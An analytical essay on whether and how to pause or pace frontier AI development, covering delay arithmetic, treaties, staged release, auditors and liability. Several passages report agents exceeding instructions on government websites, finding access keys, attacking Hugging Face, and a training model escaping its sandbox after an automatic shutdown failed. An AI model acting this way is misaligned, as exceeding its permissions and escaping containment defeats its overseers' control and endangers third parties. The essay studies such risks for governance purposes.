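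This is a strong reply, since a plan to stop at the right moment depends on forecasts that nobody can make. But a plan to stop until prediction works also depends on a forecast, because someone has to judge whether research during the halt would succeed. The case for a halt of a few years is fairly good in this respect, because researchers have far more material than they have studied. The case for expecting a complete science of prediction from existing models alone is much weaker, because someone would eventually have to build a new system to test whether the science was right.

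Karnofsky's version of a pause would end when people knew how to progress "some amount further" with negligible risk of catastrophe. The pause would then resume before they went beyond that point. He thought this sequence of pauses and small steps might last for decades. Each step would provide new evidence, but the sequence would be safe only if no single step led to a large jump in a dangerous ability.

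### How likely does a delay have to be to work?

A simple calculation shows how much a delay has to achieve to be worth its cost. Let p be the chance of a catastrophic loss without a delay, L the size of the loss, c the cost of the delay and a the chance that the delay averts a loss that would otherwise happen. The delay is worthwhile if:

a × p × L > c, or a > c / (pL)

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units, and delaying would lose 10 units. The expected loss without a delay is 20 units, so a delay is justified only if it has more than a 50 per cent chance of preventing the larger loss. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

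| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Cost of the delay | Chance of averting the loss must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 10% |
| 2% | 10,000 | 10 | 5% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 15 | 75% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 10 | Never worthwhile |

In the last row the expected loss is only 5, so even a delay that was certain to work would cause a larger loss than it prevented.

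A delay works only if researchers find a solution in time, developers use it, and nobody outside the agreement causes the catastrophe first. If the chances of these are 50, 80 and 80 per cent, each given the ones before, multiplying them gives the delay a 32 per cent chance of averting the loss. That is more than enough to justify the delay in the second row, but not in the first. With a 32 per cent chance of success, a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 10, the delay breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is about 3 per cent.

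Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent should therefore support this delay, and someone who puts it at 1 per cent should oppose it, even if they agree about everything else. Someone who thinks the chance is 10 per cent but that researchers would learn almost nothing should also oppose it. Arguments about a pause often focus on the chance of catastrophe, but a tenfold change in the chance that the delay works affects the result as much as a tenfold change in the chance of catastrophe.

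A delay can also create new dangers. If it adds half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, perhaps because a less careful developer takes the lead, the required chance of success in the first row rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If it adds a full percentage point, no delay is worthwhile in that example. The main objections to a pause concern these added dangers and the cost.

### Rivals and secret projects

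*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason Amodei gives is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues agree that a pause by the United States alone would achieve little, and estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China agreed to pause, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

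Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American AI companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers train some of their models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, and could also steal American methods. With less to copy or steal, they would progress more slowly. A unilateral pause would therefore reduce the American lead by less than it first appears, although a rival could still do its own research.

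Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a low level would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so international agreement is probably necessary. The policy writer Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later from a worse position. Lifland's plan risks this outcome in exchange for a better chance of a treaty, and its value depends mostly on how China would respond.

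A treaty would also have to prevent secret work. Inspectors have a good chance of finding a large training project, since it needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Research on better methods is much easier to hide. To detect it, Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They concede that the treaty might fail. Leaders could then have to choose between letting a secret project build superintelligence and abandoning the treaty to build it themselves.

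### A sudden jump afterwards

Suppose a government bans large training runs for two years but allows everything else. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year and a company's stock of chips doubles each year, the company's first run after the ban could be equivalent to one 36 times as large as any it could have done before. Writers on AI call this stored-up potential an overhang. AI could then advance in one very large step instead of several ordinary ones, which would be harder to predict and give society less time to adapt.

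Karnofsky's preferred pause would have covered large training runs, the chips most useful for them, and research on better methods. He feared that a narrower pause might end in extraordinarily fast progress if companies found a loophole or the public decided the warnings had been a false alarm. He still thought that an American moratorium on large training runs, with broad public support, would probably be good even if it didn't cover chips or research on methods. He thought a weakly enforced executive order that the next president might cancel would be bad, but he had low confidence in both judgements.

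The overhang argument counts against a poorly designed pause more than against pauses in general. A government could limit the size of the first training runs after a pause. But political pressure to catch up would be strongest then, and companies would have good reason to ask for a higher limit.

### Lost benefits and a halt that never ends

Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, each year of delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and a safer system built later would not help the people who died.

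Aguirre replied in 2023 that people could get nearly all the benefits they really wanted from systems below the proposed limit. This was easier to believe before anyone had seen systems above it. Models that probably exceed the limit have since solved open problems in mathematics. But a halt would not take away existing models, and doctors, scientists and companies have probably not yet found all the uses for them. During a delay, people would lose only what new models could add to existing ones, which is less than the total benefit of AI.

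A temporary halt would do much more harm if it became permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that heavy investment drives recent progress and that investors who lost confidence might not return. Wolajacy thinks a pause would probably become a long slump, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate risk of extinction.

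In the earlier example, if never restarting is as bad as the catastrophe, a 1 per cent chance of never restarting adds 10 units to the expected loss from a delay, doubling it to 20. No delay is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent, but if it is 10 per cent, a delay still needs only a 20 per cent chance of working.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of a permanent halt hard to understand, because if AI is so valuable, people will not forget about it, and later generations can decide for themselves. Grace compares the worry to refusing help while on fire for fear of never getting warm again. It does seem unlikely that every country would give up a very profitable technology forever, since biologists who paused recombinant DNA research resumed it within a year and relaxed its rules within a few more. A delay of several decades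 is much easier to imagine, and for people alive today it might be almost as bad as a permanent halt.

### Entrenched control

Stopping AI development everywhere would require a body with the power to inspect computers, question researchers and punish countries that refuse to take part. Some opponents of a global pause fear that such a body could become a lasting tyranny, which they regard as a greater danger than AI. Carlsmith, who favours building the means to slow AI development, also worries that many international ways of doing so would concentrate power and centralise AI projects.

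Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their treaty, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. They reason that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and to obey a small group, but less so if progress is slow or many companies stay about equally advanced, because the treaty would then create a new concentration of power without preventing a worse one. The treaty's executive council would start with only two members, the United States and China, which would make decisions quicker but give most of the world little influence over them.

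Amodei also opposes a halt because he believes people can build AI safely. In his view, the risk depends on how carefully developers work rather than being fixed, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Careful work can lower a risk, but outsiders need a way to tell whether it has lowered the risk enough. Anyone deciding when to end a halt faces the same problem.

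### What would count as being able to predict?

If AI development is to stop until its results can be predicted, there must be a way to test whether they can be. Forecasters could, for example, submit sealed predictions before each approved training run. They would list the dangerous abilities they expected the new model to have, how strong each would be, and how the model would behave when it did not suspect it was being tested. An independent body would then compare the predictions with the results.

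The scoring would have to penalise false alarms as well as missed dangers, since a forecaster who called every model dangerous would never miss a danger. It would also have to count failures to predict abilities that nobody had listed, which are the most worrying errors. Even then, the judges could wrongly mark a forecast of safety as correct, because a model that fails a test for an ability may still have it.

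The larger problem is that there would be too few forecasts to show that forecasters are reliable. A treaty that set its compute limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and tripled it at each step would pass 10²⁶ after five steps. If forecasters missed no danger in five independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on their miss rate would still be about 45 per cent. They would need about 300 trials without a miss to bring the bound down to 1 per cent. They could get more trials by predicting small models or by making each step smaller, but those predictions would be easier and would provide less evidence about large steps.

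MIRI's treaty would allow some of this work, because it permits monitored training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Forecasters could study the smaller models and use them to predict models trained with up to a hundred times more compute. But inspectors would allow only approved training methods, so successful forecasts would show that people can predict models trained in familiar ways. They would provide little evidence about forecasts for new methods, which are the most likely to fail.

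No track record can prove that a method works for systems unlike those in the record. But a good theory can make up for a short record, as it does for asteroids. An explanation of why a training method produces some abilities and not others would therefore justify more confidence than a list of successful forecasts. A reasonable condition for resuming development would require both an explanation and successful forecasts, along with a first step small enough that people could survive a mistake. Aguirre prefers proof, which is a stricter standard, but a proof covers only the properties that somebody has defined, and nobody has a mathematical definition of harmless behaviour in the world.

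Somebody also has to judge whether developers have met the condition. The superintelligence statement requires scientific consensus but doesn't define how much agreement is enough. If consensus meant nine in ten researchers, the prohibition would never end if more than one in ten never accepted that superintelligence could be safe. A simple majority could lift it while almost half of the experts still expected a disaster. The statement's second condition, public support, guards against experts who are out of touch with the public, but voters can't assess the technical evidence directly.

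Companies have the most information and the clearest conflict of interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his plan. Outside auditors would have less of a conflict, but Westover expects that they would rely on unprincipled judgements and face great pressure to approve without a mature science of risk assessment. The Sanders–Casar bill would give the decision to a federal agency with an advisory board of experts. The agency would be publicly accountable but would have no better science to draw on.

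Carlsmith explains why the decision is even harder between countries. An agreement to stop, which he calls red-lighting, mainly requires each side to check that the other isn't training large models. An agreement to approve further progress, which he calls green-lighting, requires them to assess a particular system together. They might have to share the methods behind it, which are valuable secrets that could help a rival build its own. Governments could agree to stop first and design the approval process later, but they would need that process urgently if the halt began to fail after two years.

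They would also have to decide what to do if research made no progress. In an invented example, building the technology carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would lose 1,000 units of value, each year of delay loses 10 units, and the technology is valuable enough to build eventually. People are initially 80 per cent confident that the prediction problem is solvable. If it is, each year brings a 20 per cent chance of a solution that removes the danger. The first year of waiting has an expected benefit of 16 units. Each year without a solution makes it more likely that the problem is unsolvable, so the expected benefit falls to about 10.2 units in the seventh year and 9.1 in the eighth. Because the eighth year's benefit is less than the 10 units lost to delay, people should wait up to seven years and then build the technology. Someone who thought the catastrophe would be ten times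 as bad would wait much longer, and might never accept the risk.

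## What can regulators do that depends less on prediction?

A government can limit the damage from a mistake without predicting the mistake. For example, it can keep a new model from most users at first, or make sure that someone can withdraw it. These measures still take judgement, but of an easier kind. A regulator who can't say how likely a model is to cause harm may still be able to say whether people would notice the harm in time and could undo it.

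In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the problem as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are often hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form AI's dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that mainly made companies disclose more. By 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough to regulate AI models like aeroplanes, with compulsory tests and government power to block or reverse releases.

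### Releasing a model in stages

Drug trials are the best-known example of staged exposure. A new drug usually goes to between 20 and 100 people in the first phase, then up to several hundred, then between 300 and 3,000. Researchers don't have to predict every side effect, because each phase limits how many people a missed one can harm. Doctors keep watching for side effects after approval because even if none of 3,000 patients has a given reaction, researchers can conclude only that its rate is probably below one in 1,000, by the rule of three.

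A company could release an AI model in the same way, allowing, for example, 1,000 uses, then 10,000, and so on up to ten million. It would look for serious harm after each stage and stop if it found any.

| Failure rate | Expected harms if ten million uses happen at once | Expected harms with stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 4.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 4.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 4.3 |

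The failure rate varies a hundredfold, but the number of harms under staged release barely changes, because a more dangerous model fails at an earlier stage. The company can therefore limit harm without knowing the rate in advance, as long as it notices harms when they occur. If it noticed only one in ten, the expected number of harms would rise to about 43.

Releasing a model in stages limits the number of failures but not the severity of each one. It would be tolerable to discover a fault through four leaked passwords, but not through four engineered viruses. Stages can also miss a danger that appears only at full scale, such as 1,200 agents organising themselves, or one that takes a year to show. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline. A model would be obsolete long before then, so AI companies are likely to use stages of days or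 weeks, which will catch only the harms that show up quickly.

The first stage also has to start earlier than it does for most products. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer could use them.

### Noticing harm and withdrawing the model

Staged release depends on reports of what went wrong. Reports of near misses are especially valuable when the harm would be irreversible. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if four safeguards fail one after another, and each fails one time in ten, independently of the others. For every catastrophe there would be about nine near misses in which three safeguards failed and the last one held, so a regulator who collected reports of them would usually get several warnings before the first catastrophe. But if all four safeguards shared a hidden weakness, there might be no warning.

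Few governments have a dependable way to collect such reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries and finds that fewer than 30 per cent have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Companies can also be slow to find or disclose incidents. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that on 25 September OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they found keys that give software access to government education data, although they gathered only public information. Separately, the evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed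 this. Legal reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so they don't apply to incidents that nobody has noticed.

Somebody then has to be able to stop the system. That September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet, which its developers had meant to prevent. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Switching off a faulty product in that time would be quick in most industries, but it is slow for an agent that can copy files or attack a website in seconds.

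Withdrawing a model works only while nobody else has a copy of its weights. It also becomes more disruptive as customers come to rely on the model. A regulator may hesitate to shut down a system that hospitals use every day, which is another reason to find faults while few people depend on it.

### Outside evaluators inside companies

When a company reports to a regulator, the company decides what to report. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators lasting access to their offices and systems, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

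This arrangement needs less prediction than a test before release, because the evaluators can watch how staff use a model and what happens when something goes wrong. They still have to judge whether the precautions they see are good enough, and they can't observe the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet.

Karpf doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned as much, the money would probably come from people with an interest in Anthropic's success. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, they would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He expects the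 relationship to resemble the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited it. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

The proposal that Amodei published in November would partly address this, though it leaves open who pays. It would require embedded evaluators and let the government block a model, so a company could no longer end the arrangement when it became inconvenient.

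*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests several protections against capture. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between the industry and auditing. Another body, with standards approved by the government, would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. These rules would make capture harder, though in a field this small a few people may still know everyone involved.

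Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust. Only the highest level would let auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline, and the second-lowest for leading companies in the near term. They add that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. For now, a regulator can learn a good deal from an audit but can't treat a clean result as proof that nothing is hidden.

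### The pacing plans of autumn 2026

Pacing means slowing development without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei set out five principles for a federal law in his November essay, and they differ in how much prediction they require.

| Principle | What would happen | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use it internally | Mostly forecasts |
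| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models | Observation, and the assumption that test behaviour carries over to real use |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders check safety practices from inside the company | Mostly observation |
| A speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build later ones | A judgement of which models are much stronger |
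| Pacing the frontier | The government blocks models that reach set levels of ability without better safety and security | Forecasts before training, tests before deployment |

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Lifland supports the first three principles and agrees that a government should be able to block releases, training and internal use. But Lifland expects bitter arguments over each decision, given the state of the science of risk assessment.

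The speed limit, the most original of the five, is meant to prevent AI systems from building ever more capable successors faster than people can follow. Suppose a new model takes four months of research at today's speed, and each model doubles the speed once researchers start using it. The first five models then arrive after 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and 7.75 months. If researchers have to wait two months before using each one, the models arrive after 4, 7, 9, 10 and 11 months. The fifth model is more than three months late because the effects of the waits add up. Nobody has to forecast how much new models will speed up research, because the wait delays later models only a little if the speedup is small and a lot if it is large.

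Lifland likes the idea but thinks the wait is too short. In Lifland's modelling, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are uncertain and are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A company could more easily avoid a rule that covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities" by dividing one large improvement into several small ones. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially.

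A waiting period also does not reduce other dangers from the same model. Thieves could steal it on the first day, and the company could use it for work unrelated to AI research.

### What the companies have already done

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait for each model that advances the frontier. Lifland estimates that keeping this up through the period of fastest progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Fourteen days also gives staff more time to find bad behaviour than the 24-hour review that Mythos Preview received before wide internal use.

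Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

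Anthropic postponed one training run, but this may delay dangerous abilities less than it seems to, because research continued and staff could keep improving their methods. Lifland's modelling puts the delay at two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Postponing the run can still be worthwhile if better security keeps thieves from stealing the next model, and that benefit doesn't depend on a long delay.

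Outsiders can't easily check what Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the time on later training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators with access to the company's computing records could settle the question.

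OpenAI's September halt was a response to something that had already happened. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company says it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and that the halt came "at a real competitive cost". It was the second halt in three months. The first, in July, followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

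Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after an 11-day halt. When OpenAI announced the restart, it said it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). As at Asilomar, work resumed under better containment, without an answer to how the systems would behave, so the halt was short and needed little prediction. But OpenAI alone decided that the new safeguards were good enough, and it didn't tell the public about the restart until about three weeks later.

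OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common limits in November. Constantin notes that OpenAI wants these limits so that cautious companies don't fall behind, but that OpenAI doesn't say what would happen to a company that broke them.

### Pausing when a test finds a danger

Well before these halts, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) set out how several companies could stop together. Unlike in a general halt, companies would continue until someone found a dangerous ability.

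1. Companies, or outside organisations, test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models.
3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator tells the other companies, which also pause work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Companies resume once they meet set safety thresholds.

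During the pause, companies would also restrict access to similar models that customers already use, and would hold back research that might help others build such models. Alaga and Schuett therefore advise companies not to publish the weights of frontier models.

In the weakest of the four versions, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. Companies could instead sign an agreement to pause, or hire a single auditor whose findings would bind them all. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

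Sharing results makes it more likely that somebody catches a danger. If five companies have models with the same dangerous ability, and each company's test has a 40 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent, provided the tests are independent. But companies would share false alarms too. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one stops the whole industry when all five models are harmless is about 23 per cent. Companies would then press for a second test before everyone had to stop, which would delay the response when the danger is real.

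The scheme doesn't require a forecast of when a dangerous ability will appear, but it does require a test that finds the ability, a threshold for failure and a definition of "similar" models. Alaga and Schuett leave the threshold and the definition open. They want a threshold high enough to make pauses rare but low enough to catch real dangers, and a single number is unlikely to do both well.

The other gap is enforcement, since by default nobody checks whether companies run the tests or stop when a model fails. Whistleblowers, investigators with access to documents and staff, or binding contracts would help. An agreement between competitors to stop work could break antitrust law, so Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party might pass on the warnings. A legal duty to pause would address the enforcement and antitrust problems more directly.

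In one survey, 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities, but experts could still disagree about which abilities are dangerous enough. A pause after testing also comes too late if a model can do irreversible damage during training.

### What the law requires once it covers a model

The laws in force mostly require companies to assess, disclose and report. Companies need little prediction to meet duties triggered by an incident, but a great deal to meet a duty to assess catastrophic risk.

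| Law | Duties that rest mainly on forecasts | Duties that rest mainly on observation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents without undue delay |
| California's SB 53, for large developers | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
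| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar plan | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |

The European law also requires adequate protection against theft, and a company can secure its computers without knowing what its next model will be able to do. California protects employees who report serious dangers, which helps uncover problems missing from a company's own forecast.

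California's definition of a critical incident excludes many near misses. It mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that attacked a company without injuring anyone might not qualify, although such cases are among the most useful warnings a regulator could get.

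Penalties vary widely. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any developer with the strictest duties. The European Union can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The United States has no comparable federal statute, but its government has still forced a company to withdraw models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6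 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

Early access lets officials observe a model instead of relying on its developer's forecast, though 30 days is short for finding rare failures. The June order shows that a government can remove a hosted model quickly. It also shows why procedure matters. A company can't prepare for an unpublished standard, and an official could use the same power to punish a company for its politics. In his June essay, Amodei proposed limiting the power to block models to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others. In November he added that such decisions should follow a well-defined process.

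### Learning from harm, and paying for it

Howell favors rules for particular uses over general ones, combined with insurance and ways to compensate people after harm. Rules for particular uses make prediction easier. If software reads chest X-rays, a regulator can test it on chest X-rays and count the mistakes, whereas the developer of a general model can't list everything customers will ask it to do.

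But regulators won't get a second chance to prevent some harms, and rules for particular uses wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face attack, which didn't come from a product.

The World Internet Conference report sensibly recommends quick containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms and steady monitoring for those that build up slowly. Where damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests, thresholds and a means of shutdown to be in place before deployment. Regulators still need some foresight to sort harms into these groups, but they have to judge how bad a harm could get rather than how likely it is.

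Legal liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, encourages care without telling companies which precautions to take. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI regulations should not excuse them. Courts can wait until they know what happened, but they then have to decide whether the company should have foreseen it, which is often the question that prediction couldn't answer.

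Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $100 million. If a precaution would remove the danger for $1 billion, society should want the company to take it, but the shareholders might not. Amodei and Mowshowitz both conclude that liability is necessary but insufficient.

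Compulsory insurance could close some of this gap, because an insurer that stands to lose money has a reason to inspect the company. But an insurer needs a rough estimate of the odds of a loss to set a premium, and AI has no long record of losses like the one for house fires. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments for decisions on excluding AI risks from their policies, and recommend that governments settle these requests quickly and require explicit cover from frontier companies that sell to the state. Insurers will probably cover ordinary losses and exclude the largest ones, so the public would still bear the risk of a catastrophe.

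### Defences outside the AI industry

Strengthening society's general defences requires the least knowledge of AI. A hospital that can restore its records from backups is better protected from ransomware, whoever wrote it. Good ventilation slows the spread of an airborne germ, whether it came from a laboratory, a terrorist or an animal. Planners have to know what kind of harm to prepare for, but not which model might cause it, or when. These defences also work against models that no regulator controls, including stolen ones and those from other countries. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built or maliciously used AI.

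Their main limit is speed. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows about a millionfold in 100 days, so a vaccine that takes 100 days to develop would arrive after most of the early damage. Software has a similar problem when attackers can exploit a flaw within hours but a hospital needs weeks to install the patch. Against sudden harms, measures that are already working on the first day, such as clean indoor air, stocks of protective masks and offline backups, would protect people more than a response that starts after the alarm.
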